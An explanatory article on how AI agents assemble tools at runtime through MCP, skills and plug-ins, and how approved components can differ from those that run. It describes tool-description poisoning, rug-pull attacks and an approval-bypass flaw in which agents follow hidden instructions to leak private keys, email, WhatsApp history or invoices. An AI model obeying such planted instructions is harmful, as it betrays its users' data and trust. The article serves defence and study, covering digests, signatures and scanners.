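# Runtime tool composition in AI agents and the gap between reviewed and executed components

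## How an agent assembles its components while it runs

Runtime tool composition is the assembly of an AI agent's components while the agent runs. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that searches a database or one that sends an email. A component is anything the agent uses to act, from a single tool to a whole partner agent. Developers can fix the tools in advance, and often do for small agents. But many agents look up tools in the middle of a task, connect to the programs that offer them, and disconnect afterwards. Agents can also add and remove larger components as they run, such as a package of instructions, a helper program, a model on another company's computers, or another firm's agent.

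Before an agent may use a component, someone usually reviews it, as when a security team reads the code or a user reads a prompt and clicks "allow". The reviewed component is the exact code, text or service they examined, and the executed component is exactly what runs when the agent acts. If a company installs a program once and doesn't change it, the two are normally the same. But an agent that assembles its components while it runs can execute something nobody examined, without anyone having decided that it should.

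### Tools, skills, plug-ins and registries

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or move money by itself. To act, it writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, and the program around the model carries out the request. For each tool, the model receives only a tool definition, which contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the format of the inputs, and not the code behind the tool.

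Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a directory containing instructions for a task. Its main file is SKILL.md, and the directory may also hold scripts and reference material. The agent loads every skill's name and description at startup and reads the full instructions only when a task seems to need them. A skill can therefore go unused for months and then supply both instructions and code within a single task.

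A plug-in is an installable bundle. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it can contain skills, definitions of subordinate agents, tool servers, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. An enabled plug-in is active in every session, even unrelated ones, and anything it runs has the user's privileges, so it can delete any file the user can delete.

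People find or fetch these packages through a registry, which is a catalogue of components. Registries aimed at users are often called marketplaces. A Claude Code marketplace is a file that lists plug-ins and where to fetch each one, so the file and the plug-ins can be stored on different computers with different owners. Only some registries vet their entries.

### The exchange between client and server

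Most of the examples that follow use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools offered by separate programs. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*) and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol project's blog. The current revision is named for its release date, 2026-07-28, and the next is targeted for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026, roadmap). When the maintainers announced the July revision, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

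The protocol has three participants. The host is the application that the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. The server is a separate program that offers tools. Between them the host creates a client, one for each server, which handles the messages. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* follows a request about the weather through the whole exchange, which runs like this:

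1. The client connects. It launches a local server as a subprocess on the user's own machine and trades messages with it directly, or it sends web requests to a remote server's address. Older revisions began with a handshake that opened a session. The July revision dropped both. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. A client may first send a discovery request to learn what the server supports, but it can skip that step.
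2. The client sends the request `tools/list`, and the server returns its tool definitions. One of them in the example has the name `weather_current`, a sentence describing what it does, and two inputs, a location and a choice of units. The reply includes a hint that the client may keep the list for five minutes before fetching it again.
3. The host merges the lists from all its servers and places the definitions in the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next output.
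4. The model chooses a tool by comparing the user's request with the descriptions.
5. The client finds the server that offers a tool of that name and sends it a `tools/call` request with the name and the inputs, here "San Francisco" and "imperial".
6. The server runs its code and returns a result. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

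The fourth step has no counterpart in ordinary software, where a program normally calls a function because a programmer wrote that call. An agent chooses a call based on descriptions that the server developers wrote and whatever else is in its context. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call, and that the application should show the user the inputs before sending them. The protocol doesn't require any particular form of user interaction, so each host decides how much to ask.

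A `tools/call` request contains the tool's name, the inputs, and metadata about the protocol and client, but nothing that identifies which version of the code should run. The server can report its own name and version for debugging and compatibility, but this proves nothing about the code. The specification's list of fields for a tool definition doesn't include a fingerprint or signature either. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) objected that tool definitions in an earlier revision "lack verifiable authenticity or integrity markers" and proposed an extension to add them. The July revision changed much of how messages travel but did not fill this gap.

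A server may also change its tools while a client is using it. A client subscribed to these changes should receive a notice and will normally fetch the new list, but the protocol does not guarantee that every notice arrives.

The third step uses many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) when there are many servers, so hosts have begun to postpone it. Model Context Protocol's *client best practices* compares an agent that loads every definition at the start, using about 150,000 tokens, with one that loads only what the task requires, using about 2,000. The second agent begins with little more than a search tool. The model searches for a capability, reads a few one-line descriptions, fetches the full definition of a promising tool, and calls it. The document applies the same idea to whole servers. The host keeps a list of available servers and connects to one only when the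 model decides the task needs it. A skill can also declare which servers it requires, so that the host connects to them when the skill is invoked.

This saves money and can improve the model's choices, since it has fewer irrelevant tools to pick from. It also means nobody can list in advance exactly which components a task will use. A reviewer can examine the pool of components, but the agent selects from it during the task.

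### How an ordinary application gets its parts

In conventional software, most components are settled before the program runs. Suppose a developer wants a payroll program to produce PDF files and picks an existing PDF library to do it. The library becomes a dependency, which is software that the program needs in order to work. The PDF library in turn needs a compression library, which is a transitive dependency of the payroll program because the program needs it only indirectly. The developer may never have heard of the compression library, and a modest program can have hundreds of transitive dependencies.

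Developers can specify which copy of a library they want in several ways. Publishers keep their source code in a version-control system, where a commit is one recorded state of all the files. A version tag is a readable label, such as "v2.1", that the publisher attaches to a commit and, in common systems, can later move to another. A digest is more reliable because it is a short string computed from the content itself, so identical files have the same digest, and changing a single character produces a different one.

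A digital signature identifies who vouches for the content. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. This does not establish that the content is safe, since a harmful file can also have a valid signature.

When the developer builds the payroll program, a package manager works out which libraries the program needs, both direct and transitive, and downloads them. This step, which turns a name or request into a specific component to run, is called resolution. The package manager can record the result in a lock file, which lists the exact version, and usually the digest, of every installed package. The developer then tests the program with those libraries and ships it. Later builds will use the same libraries unless somebody changes the lock file, and a reviewer can use the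 list as a starting point for finding out what is in the program.

Agents differ from ordinary applications in degree. Ordinary applications also load extensions and call web services while they run, and an agent's host application is itself a conventional program that can have its own lock file. But that lock file does not cover a server that a user adds or a skill that the model picks because its description matches the task. Those components are resolved later, often repeatedly, and sometimes on someone else's computer.

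### Copied files, fetched programs and remote services

Components reach an agent in three ways, and they differ in what a reviewer can get hold of.

Some components, usually including skills and plug-ins, are files copied to the user's machine. Claude Code, for example, copies a marketplace plug-in into a directory in a local cache. Anthropic notes that this directory is named after a version string that changes with every update. The files stay in place between updates, so a reviewer can open them, compute their digests and compare those with the digests of an approved copy.

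Other components are programs that a launcher fetches when the agent starts them. Many local MCP servers work this way. The user's settings hold only a short command, and Anthropic's guide to connecting servers gives `npx -y @example/mcp-server` as a typical one. Here `npx` is a launcher for JavaScript packages (`uvx` does the same for Python), and `-y` skips the installation prompt. The launcher looks up the package name, downloads the package and its dependencies if it has no suitable copy, and runs the result. Because this command doesn't specify a version, the launcher can look up the package again at each start, and the same line in the settings can run different code in March and in June.

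The third way stores only an address on the user's machine. Remote MCP servers, hosted models and partner agents run on their operators' computers, and the client sends them requests and receives replies. The user has no files to read or compute a digest from, and the operator can replace the software between two requests.

One package can combine all three. A Claude Code plug-in consists of copied files, but those files may include the command that launches a local server and the address of a remote one. Somebody who reads every file in the plug-in will see the command and the address, but none of the code that the servers run.

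### An agent that pays invoices

Take a firm that uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. An invoice arrives by email as a PDF. The agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, checks that the supplier is genuine, and prepares a bank transfer. It has five components:

- The invoice plug-in holds a skill with the firm's matching rules and a script that extracts totals from PDF files.
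- The ledger server is a local MCP server, which a launcher starts on the firm's machine. Its tools look up purchase orders in the accounting database.
- The payments server is a remote MCP server that the firm's bank operates. Its tools prepare transfers.
- The hosted model, which makes the choices, runs on its provider's computers.
- The partner agent belongs to a credit-information company. It receives a supplier's name and bank details and returns a judgement on whether the supplier is genuine.

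Each has its own approver and its own moment of approval.

| Component | How it reaches the agent | Who approves it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice plug-in | Files copied to the machine | IT administrator | At installation |
| Ledger server | Program fetched by a launcher | Accounts clerk, at a prompt | In the first interactive session |
| Payments server | Remote service | Finance manager, by signing in at the bank | When the firm sets up the connection |
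| Hosted model | Remote service | IT administrator | When the firm opens the account and enters the model's name in the settings |
| Partner agent | Remote service | Finance manager | When the firm signs the contract |

All five decisions come before the first invoice, and no single person makes them all. The credit-information company chose the partner agent's tools, its model and any partners it has, and the finance manager has probably never seen them.

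During the work, the host may ask the clerk for a different kind of approval. When the agent is about to use a tool, the host may show a prompt with the tool's name and inputs, such as the amount and account for a transfer. In Claude Code, the approval requirements depend on the type of tool, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. The clerk can approve an action once or, where the prompt offers it, save a "don't ask again" rule, which Anthropic limits to what the prompt's option named. A clerk who approves a transfer is judging an amount and a payee. The prompt doesn't show whether the code behind the tool is the code that somebody once examined, and the clerk would have no way to find out.

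How the firm sets up the agent decides whether even the earlier approvals take place. If the ledger server's settings are in a project file that the accounts team shares, Claude Code asks the user before starting the server in an interactive session. Anthropic also prevents a freshly downloaded project from approving its own servers. If the firm runs the agent unattended overnight, Claude Code cannot show the prompt and loads the server without asking, unless the firm has blocked that server or excluded the project's settings. If the ledger server had instead come inside the invoice plug-in, Claude Code would have started it automatically once the administrator enabled the plug-in. The clerk's row in the table would then be empty, though the same program would be reading the same database.

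## Where the reviewed component and the executed component come apart

Suppose that someone at the firm reads the ledger server's code in March, and that the agent uses the server to look up a purchase order in June. Whether the March review still applies depends on how the server's name turned into code on each occasion. That step, resolution, behaves like a mathematical function:

`component = resolve(name, time, context)`

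The name is whatever the agent or its settings hold, such as a package name or a web address. The context is everything else that affects which component the name resolves to, including the registry the launcher consults, the copies already on the machine, and the user's account. When the model chooses the component, the context also includes the text in the model's context window.

The vocabulary comes from research on operating systems. Saltzer's *Naming and Binding of Objects* (1978) defines a context as a partial mapping from names to objects, and resolving as using a context to find an object from its name. One problem Saltzer listed was "unstable bindings", which change unpredictably between definition and use. In Saltzer's scheme, an altered catalogue is a different context, but listing time as a separate input makes it harder to forget that a registry can change while its address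 and the user's settings stay the same.

A review examines the function's value at one time, and execution uses its value at a later one:

`reviewed component = resolve(name, t₁, c₁)`

`executed component = resolve(name, t₂, c₂)`

An approval covers the executed component if it is identical to the reviewed one, or if the approver accepted a set of components that includes everything the function could return when the agent acts. An IT administrator who approves a plug-in with a stated digest relies on the two components being identical. A finance manager who connects the bank's payments server accepts any component the bank chooses to run at that address. Firms reasonably trust their banks in this way, but the manager's approval is a judgement about the bank and doesn't show that anyone examined the code.

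The two conditions determine whether the review is evidence about the component that runs. Neither makes that component safe, because the reviewer may have missed a flaw that is also in an identical copy. A changed copy may even be safer if the change repaired the flaw.

The reviewed and executed components can differ even within a day, because context alone may change the result. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a complaint from users of a skill toolkit that it calls different package managers in different circumstances, with unpredictable results. *WebAgents* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, which ties a verified package to the configuration the user approved, such as the models, tools and permissions available to it, and requires the same tie to hold when execution begins. Including the configuration matters because identical code can do far more damage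 with wider permissions.

### Six points where they can differ

Resolving a name usually takes several steps. Saltzer described how a context can map a name to a lower-level name, which another context must resolve, and so on until a context holds the object itself. The last context for the invoice plug-in is the firm's own disk, but for the payments server it is a computer at the bank, which nobody from the firm can inspect.

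An agent's chain often starts earlier than a conventional program's, because the model must first turn a request into a tool name. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The agencies recommend a standard description format that avoids persuasive language.

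The name then resolves to a version, and the version to the bytes in the files. Jia and colleagues analysed more than 1.43 million skills and found that few declared a version. They also cite a discussion among Claude Code users about skills shared as copied snapshots, which lose their original repository, path and version. A reviewer who wants to pin a skill without a version can do so only by its bytes.

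A component whose bytes are identical to the reviewed version can still load different dependencies, and the code behind a service address can change without the address changing. A component may also call other components. In the same collection of skills, Jia and colleagues found that 22.25% depended on an external service and 8.92% on another skill.

For the invoice agent, the points look like this:

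| Point | In the invoice agent | What the approval covered | What can differ at execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to name | The model picks a tool to check a supplier | The partner agent, as a service the firm may use | Another tool, whose description fits the request better |
| Name to version | The launcher looks up the ledger server's package | A command containing the package name | A newer release |
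| Version to bytes | A second computer installs the plug-in from the tag "v2.1" | The files the administrator read on the first computer | Other files, if the publisher has moved the tag |
| Bytes to dependencies | The plug-in's script loads a PDF library | The script | Another copy of the library, or of something the library needs |
| Address to code | The client asks the bank's server to prepare a transfer | The bank, as operator | Any software the bank has installed since |
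| Component to further components | The partner agent consults its own tools and partners | The contract with the credit-information company | Any tool, model or partner the company adds |

Only the administrator and whoever read the plug-in's script approved any content. The other approvals covered a name, a command or an organisation. One mismatch is enough for the executed component to differ from the reviewed one, so a firm that pins the ledger server's version has dealt with only one row of the table.

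### Checking at one time and using at another

Programmers have long known a similar error, called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed. In the textbook case, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. If another program replaces the file between those two steps, the first program writes to something the user had no right to change. An atomic operation prevents this by combining the check and the use so that nothing can happen between them.

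Component approval has the same gap between check and use, but over a much longer period. In the textbook case, the substitution must happen within a fraction of a second, whereas a component reviewed in March can change at any point before it runs in June. People can't repeat their review before every call, but a computer can compare digests each time. It must then run the same copy that it compared, because looking up the name again could return a different one.

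Permissions, like components, can become outdated. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical firm that gives a scheduling component broad access at start-up. An intruder later compromises the component, and the agent continues to rely on the stored permission to carry out sensitive account operations. Checking permission at every call would limit what the intruder could do, but would not by itself reveal that the component had changed.

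An agent can run a component before the check on it has finished. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could execute code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) compares this flaw, which Anthropic has since fixed, to a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

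Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on agent security and traced several of the problems in them to authorisation that a system checks once and then trusts forever. Two of the papers dealt with data that goes stale and four with threats to MCP, and neither group cited the other. Rashidi suggests that the usual remedy for stale data, checking again immediately before use, could also work for tool definitions, but bases this on the structure of the two problems and did not test it. The suggestion seems sound wherever the client holds something it can compare, but it offers little help with the code behind a remote service, which the client never sees.

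### What TOCTOU-Bench measured

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents for time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) errors. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They removed the tasks designed to test malicious instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls, since the error requires a check followed by a use. The remaining 66 tasks became TOCTOU-Bench. They reviewed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand and judged that 56 tasks were open to the error.

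The researchers then tried three defences on an agent that ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- Rewriting the user's request, to discourage plans that check first and act later, reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own sequences, and 14% in the sequences that the agent planned.
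- Fusing a risky pair into one operation reduced the average time between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. A trajectory is the sequence of calls an agent carries out. If each task produced one trajectory, the number of vulnerable trajectories fell from about eight to about five, which is too few for a precise estimate. The shorter interval is the clearer result, although the defences did not eliminate it.

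In these tests, the data changes. The invoice agent would have the same problem if it read a supplier's account number from the purchase order and prepared the transfer two seconds later, after somebody had edited the number. The payment would go to the wrong account even if every tool were exactly the one the firm reviewed. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this problem in browser agents, where the page may change during the seconds the model takes to choose its next action.

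A substituted component is a related problem that needs a different fix, because rereading the account number would not reveal new code in the ledger server. Checking the server's digest also would not reveal an edited account number. The 12% and 8% therefore don't estimate how often agents run components that nobody reviewed.

### Discovery, implementation and invocation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SOK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), sort existing research on agents' run-time supply chains, meaning everything an agent acquires from outside as it works. They treat data and tools separately, and divide the tool side into three phases, each of which they write as a function:

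- Discovery turns an intention into a tool's identifier: `resolve(intent) → tool ID`.
- Implementation turns the identifier into running code: `load(tool ID) → code`.
- Invocation runs the tool with particular inputs, credentials and accessible resources, and produces an output and side effects: `invoke(tool, inputs, context) → (output, effects)`.

Discovery corresponds to the move from request to name. It fails when a model chooses a tool because its description closely matches common requests, or when the model invents a plausible package name that somebody else has registered. Implementation groups the version, the bytes and the dependencies into one step, which is rather coarse for deciding what to check, because a version number, a digest and a lock file each pin something different. The step also assumes that somebody fetches code and starts it, so it doesn't clearly cover a remote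 server whose operator replaces the software behind an unchanged address.

Some failures in the taxonomy involve no gap between the reviewed and executed components. Yang and colleagues' implementation category includes a tool that behaves well until a particular trigger appears. If the reviewer examined the same bytes that later run, the two components are identical, and comparing their digests would not reveal the problem the reviewer missed. In invocation failures, the right tool may run the right code, but with harmful inputs or more privilege than the task needs.

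The researchers pair each phase with an existing defence. Fixed lists of permitted tools address invented names, signed bills of materials (inventories of a system's parts) address altered dependencies, and narrow permissions address excessive privilege. They also point out that a manipulated agent can use a fully verified tool to do something its user never authorised.

### How much of this is new

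Yang and colleagues argue that an agent's dependencies differ in kind from those of ordinary software. In their account, conventional developers declare a finite list of components and verify them before deployment, whereas an agent's list is open-ended and nobody can write it out in advance. They call the agent's version "Stochastic Dependency Resolution", meaning that the choice of component is partly probabilistic.

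Their account overstates how closely conventional software matches what was reviewed. A library name identifies one exact file before deployment only if the developer has pinned it, for instance with a lock file, and ordinary programs have loaded new code after review for years. In *Execute This!*, Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues (2014) studied Android apps that fetched additional code while running. A malicious app could pass an app store's inspection and acquire its harmful functions afterwards, and honest developers could introduce vulnerabilities by accident.

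Browser extensions had the same weakness. Chrome for Developers' *Manifest V3* explains that remotely hosted code allowed "unreviewed code to be executed in extensions". The Chromium Blog's *Manifest V3 now available on M88 Beta* (2020) announced new rules under which an extension may execute only JavaScript that is inside its package and subject to review. According to Chrome for Developers' *Deal with remote hosted code violations*, the ban on remotely hosted code also covers code that an extension's dependencies bring in, including Google's own libraries. A few narrow exceptions remain, such as scripts that users supply themselves.

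In Saltzer's terms, Google replaced containment by name with containment by value, so the package must hold a copy of the code instead of a reference to it. An agent's developers could do the same for scripts and local servers, but not for the bank's payments server, which is useful only because the bank runs it.

Several agent researchers also describe much of the problem as familiar. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that attackers can compromise MCP servers through dependencies, maintainers' accounts and build systems, "like any software package". *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) makes the same point about components that turn malicious after earning trust, but considers them more dangerous in MCP because people without technical training install servers without any code review. This changes who is exposed, but the mechanism is the same. OWASP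 (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives agentic supply chains their own category, though that doesn't settle whether the problem is new.

The Chrome rule also shows a limit of the comparison with older software. It bans remote code but not remote data, which makes sense for a browser because data doesn't normally control its actions. A language model has no such reliable boundary between code and data. A tool description is data to the program that transmits it, yet it influences what the agent does next. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) observes that editing a description can change an agent's behaviour without altering any code or package version, and that conventional supply-chain tools do not check descriptions. The organisation behind the paper has an interest in this finding because it is developing products to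 address the problem, but the observation follows from how models choose tools. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) similarly separates skill registries from package registries because skills combine code with natural-language instructions.

Jia and colleagues' results support both sides. They found that 58.73% of skills share a name with another skill and that few declare their dependencies. These are old problems that package managers already have ways to reduce, and the researchers recommend structured dependency lists and records similar to lock files. But skill authors often mention a dependency only in a sentence of instructions, where conventional inventory tools would miss it, so Jia and colleagues had to build an analyser that looked for evidence in the prose as well as in the code.

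Selection by description is the clearest departure from older practice. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) compares today's skill marketplaces to the early years of npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, but notes that an agent can select a skill by matching descriptions instead of looking up an exact name. A package manager normally returns the same package if the name, registry contents and settings are the same. According to the Australian guidance, a model may choose differently between two requests that look identical, because its output is partly random and the rest of its context may have changed.

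`resolve` is therefore not strictly a function when it maps a request to a tool name. A reviewer can record which tool the model chose in March, but the model may choose a different one in June. The approval therefore has to cover every tool the model could pick, which is practical only if the list is short. The agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and verifying the list regularly. Yang and colleagues propose going further by putting a verified resolution engine, backed by cryptographically secured registries, between the request and the tool, but they have not built one. Such a registry could prove that the chosen tool came from a particular publisher, but it would still need a way to decide which tool a request in ordinary language calls for.

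## Tool definitions that change after approval

A tool's definition can change after a firm approves it, even if the firm keeps its list of approved tools short enough that the model has little room to choose badly. The list contains only names, and each tool's server sends the definition again whenever the client fetches it. The text that arrives in June may differ from the text somebody approved in March, and the agent may then behave differently even though the tool's name is the same. Security researchers call a malicious post-approval change a rug pull.

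### A description is also an instruction

The ledger server in the invoice agent might offer a tool with this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "find_purchase_order",
  "description": "Find a purchase order by its number. Amounts are in euros.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_number": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_number"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
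}
```

The description is documentation for the accounts clerk, but it is also part of the text that determines the model's next action. If the server's developer changes "euros" to "cents" in the description and leaves the code alone, the model will divide each amount by 100 before it prepares a transfer. This corrects an expensive mistake if the amounts are in cents, but if they are in euros, suppliers will receive a hundredth of what the firm owes them.

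A tool's description can also contain instructions unrelated to the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports an experiment with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The description of a tool for adding numbers contained instructions to read private files, including a login key, and pass their contents as an extra input. The agent followed them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid most of the input. Showing the full description and inputs would have given the user a reason to refuse.

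The other experiment connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and an untrusted server with an adding tool. The adding tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to a different address, and the agent did so through the trusted server, even when the user had specified the recipient. The agent did not need to call the adding tool. A description can take effect as soon as the host places it in the model's context, so an approval prompt that appears only when the agent calls the tool may come too late.

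The `annotations` field in the definition deserves the same care. It holds hints about a tool's behaviour, and a client may skip its confirmation prompt for a tool marked as read-only. In a post about these hints, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. The specification therefore tells clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. But according to the same post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. With such a client, a server could change one hint after installation and remove the prompt that would have drawn the user's attention.

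### What the client stores

The effect of a change to a tool definition depends on what the client recorded when someone approved the tool. Bhatt and colleagues observe that clients often record only a name or a session-long approval, and typically don't check the complete definition again before each call.

| What the client records | What can change without a new prompt |
|---|---|
| The name of a settings entry | The command that launches the server, and so the whole server |
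| The server | Any definition the server sends |
| The tool's name | The description, inputs and hints under that name |
| The full settings entry | The package that the command fetches, and the definitions its server sends |
| A digest of the tool definition | The code behind the definition |

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification leaves this choice to the client. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server may not vary its list of tools from one connection to another, but it may vary the list according to the caller's permissions. An administrator who reviews the ledger server from an account with broad permissions may therefore see different tools from those the clerk's agent receives.

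Clients must now opt in to receive change notices, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A notice indicates only that the tool list has changed, without identifying the tool or including the old and new text. The specification's rules for tools don't require the client to show the user what changed or ask for approval again.

A notice that the tool list has changed mainly helps the client manage its stored copy of the list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) explains that the notice makes this copy out of date at once, even if the server had marked it as fresh for another few minutes. The server may also change its tools before that period ends, so for a while the model may read the approved description while the server runs new code. A malicious server can omit the notice and return different text at the next request, so to detect changes, a client has to compare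 definitions every time it fetches them.

Legitimate servers also change their tool definitions. In the official development kit for the TypeScript programming language, one line of code replaces a tool's description while the server is running, and the kit sends the notice automatically. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Notifications* adds "and email it" to the description of a tool that runs the weekly report. A user who approved the tool when it only produced reports might reasonably want to know about the added emailing.

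Clients respond to the notice differently. The code editor Zed began reloading tools automatically after a change by Sørnes and Zubiaga, *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. Before that, users had to restart a server to see its new tools. In a forum post, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user of Cursor's command-line program complained that it ignored the notice until the next session. That delays harmful descriptions as well as useful ones, but both load when the program restarts.

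*MCP-38*, a threat catalogue by Shen, Toyoda and Leung, lists rug pulls as entry MCP-16. It groups them with other threats that are possible because MCP requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or the integrity of its content. Its remedies for this category include signing definitions and having clients identify packages by their content.

### Two demonstrations from 2025

Invariant Labs' notification of 1 April 2025 also warned that a server could change a description after the client had approved it. The two experiments above did not test this, because their descriptions were malicious from the start, but a later demonstration did. According to PolicyLayer, a security vendor, Invariant Labs built a server with a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. When Cursor launched the server a second time, the server returned a different description, with instructions for the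 agent to forward the user's WhatsApp history through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server. PolicyLayer describes this as research, not an attack on a real user. No check compared the definitions from the two launches.

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (11 April 2025) cites the WhatsApp work and offers a scanner that stores digests of tool descriptions and reports when they change. The suggested command, `uvx mcp-scan@latest`, downloads the newest release of the scanner each time it is run, so the scanner itself can also change without the user reviewing it.

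Cursor also had a flaw in how it stored approvals. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) examines how it handled a team's shared project settings. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) Each entry in the settings file had a name and a command for launching an MCP server. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but tied the approval to the name alone. A colleague, or an intruder with a colleague's access, could then replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking whenever the user opened the project.

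The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025, and an update followed on 29 July. When they tested the update, any edit to the entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. MITRE's official record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), confirms that the flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4 and that version 1.3 fixed it. It rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needed write access to the shared project or to the user's files.

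This flaw involved a changed launch command, although people sometimes cite it as an example of a changed tool description. The fix covers only the settings entry. An unchanged entry whose command doesn't specify a version can still fetch a newer package, whose server sends new tool descriptions. Version 1.3 moved Cursor from the first row of the table above to the fourth.

### ETDI as an algorithm

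The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in June 2025, belongs in the last row. It requires providers to sign each definition and to issue a new version for any change. Their pseudocode for the client works as follows:

1. Verify the signature on the definition with the provider's public key. If this fails, reject the tool.
2. Look up the approved record for the tool's identifier. If there is none, ask the user to approve the tool.
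3. If the version is the same as in the record, compute a digest of the definition and compare it with the stored one. If they differ, ask the user again.
4. If the version is newer, ask the user again.
5. If the version is older, log a warning and let local policy decide.
6. Unless the user or the policy has refused, store the identifier, version, digest and permissions as the new record.

The signature and the digest detect changes made by different parties. Someone who alters the definition on its way to the client cannot produce a valid signature without the provider's private key. A provider who alters its own definition can sign the new text, so the signature check passes. The digest check in step 3 detects that change, even if the provider keeps the same version number to avoid a prompt.

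Step 5 needs more work before anyone builds on it. Its pseudocode contains only a warning and a comment about policy before continuing to the storage step. Without a policy that blocks older versions, the client would accept an outdated definition and record it as approved without prompting the user. The provider may have withdrawn that version because of a flaw. The client could prevent this by asking the user for approval or refusing the older definition.

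Bhatt and colleagues assume an honest user and an honest client, and they acknowledge that their scheme depends on wide adoption and on prompts that people can understand. They released code to show that the scheme is feasible, but MCP has not adopted it. A later proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a digest for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July revision's list of changes doesn't include it. An Internet-Draft hosted by the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, also covers signed tool definitions and rug-pull detection.

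A client already receives the full definition, so it can store digests without waiting for any of these proposals. Even if they are adopted, the client should compute the digest itself, because a dishonest server could publish the old digest with a changed definition.

### One invoice tool with a stored digest

Suppose the clerk's client stored a digest of the complete `find_purchase_order` definition in March. By June, any of these changes might have occurred:

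| Change at the ledger server | Digest comparison | Client's response |
|---|---|---|
| The description says "cents" instead of "euros" | Differs | Asks again |
| The developer corrects a spelling mistake | Differs | Asks again |
| The description asks the model to attach thirty unpaid invoices | Differs | Asks again |
| The server adds another tool | No record for the new tool | Asks about the new tool |
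| The code copies every purchase order to an outside address | Matches | Runs the tool |

Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance team connects its agent to an outside service that validates suppliers' bank details. The service's owner within the team approves it without a separate security review. Later, a developer changes the tool's description but keeps its name and the summary that users see. The new description includes an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the agent's next request, supposedly to detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a plausible answer but also sends the invoice data to the outside service.

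Comparing digests would have detected this change before the model read the new text, provided the client withheld the definition until somebody approved it. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer writes. The advice is sound, although the post also promotes several Microsoft products for doing so.

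The comparison cannot distinguish the spelling correction from the request for invoices. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* describes a routine update from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 in which the maintainer rewords three descriptions. Each change triggers an alert, but the digests don't show whether it is malicious. The post suggests putting changes that come with a new version number in a queue for re-approval instead of alerting the security team, which works if somebody reads the queue. A prompt that shows the old and new text side by side would be far more useful to the clerk than a notice that something has changed.

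Careless digest code also causes false alarms. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, describes a check that wrongly reported 34 of 781 records as outdated because it computed digests from raw text, while the original program had first removed surrounding spaces. A client needs to write out each definition in a fixed format before computing the digest, so that a harmless change in spacing or field order does not trigger a prompt.

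Developers can also run the comparison outside the client. A DataStax project stores digests of its tools, prompts and resources in a lock file and compares them with what its servers currently offer whenever someone changes the project. Any difference fails the automated build, and developers can see exactly what changed. The checker only requests the list of tools and never runs them, so it is safe to use on a server that nobody trusts yet. It doesn't detect changes that a remote server makes to its definitions between builds.

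### Identical definition, different code

The last row of the invoice table shows the main limit of any digest of a tool definition. The digest covers only the text that the server sends about the tool, so the server's operator can replace the tool's code without changing the digest.

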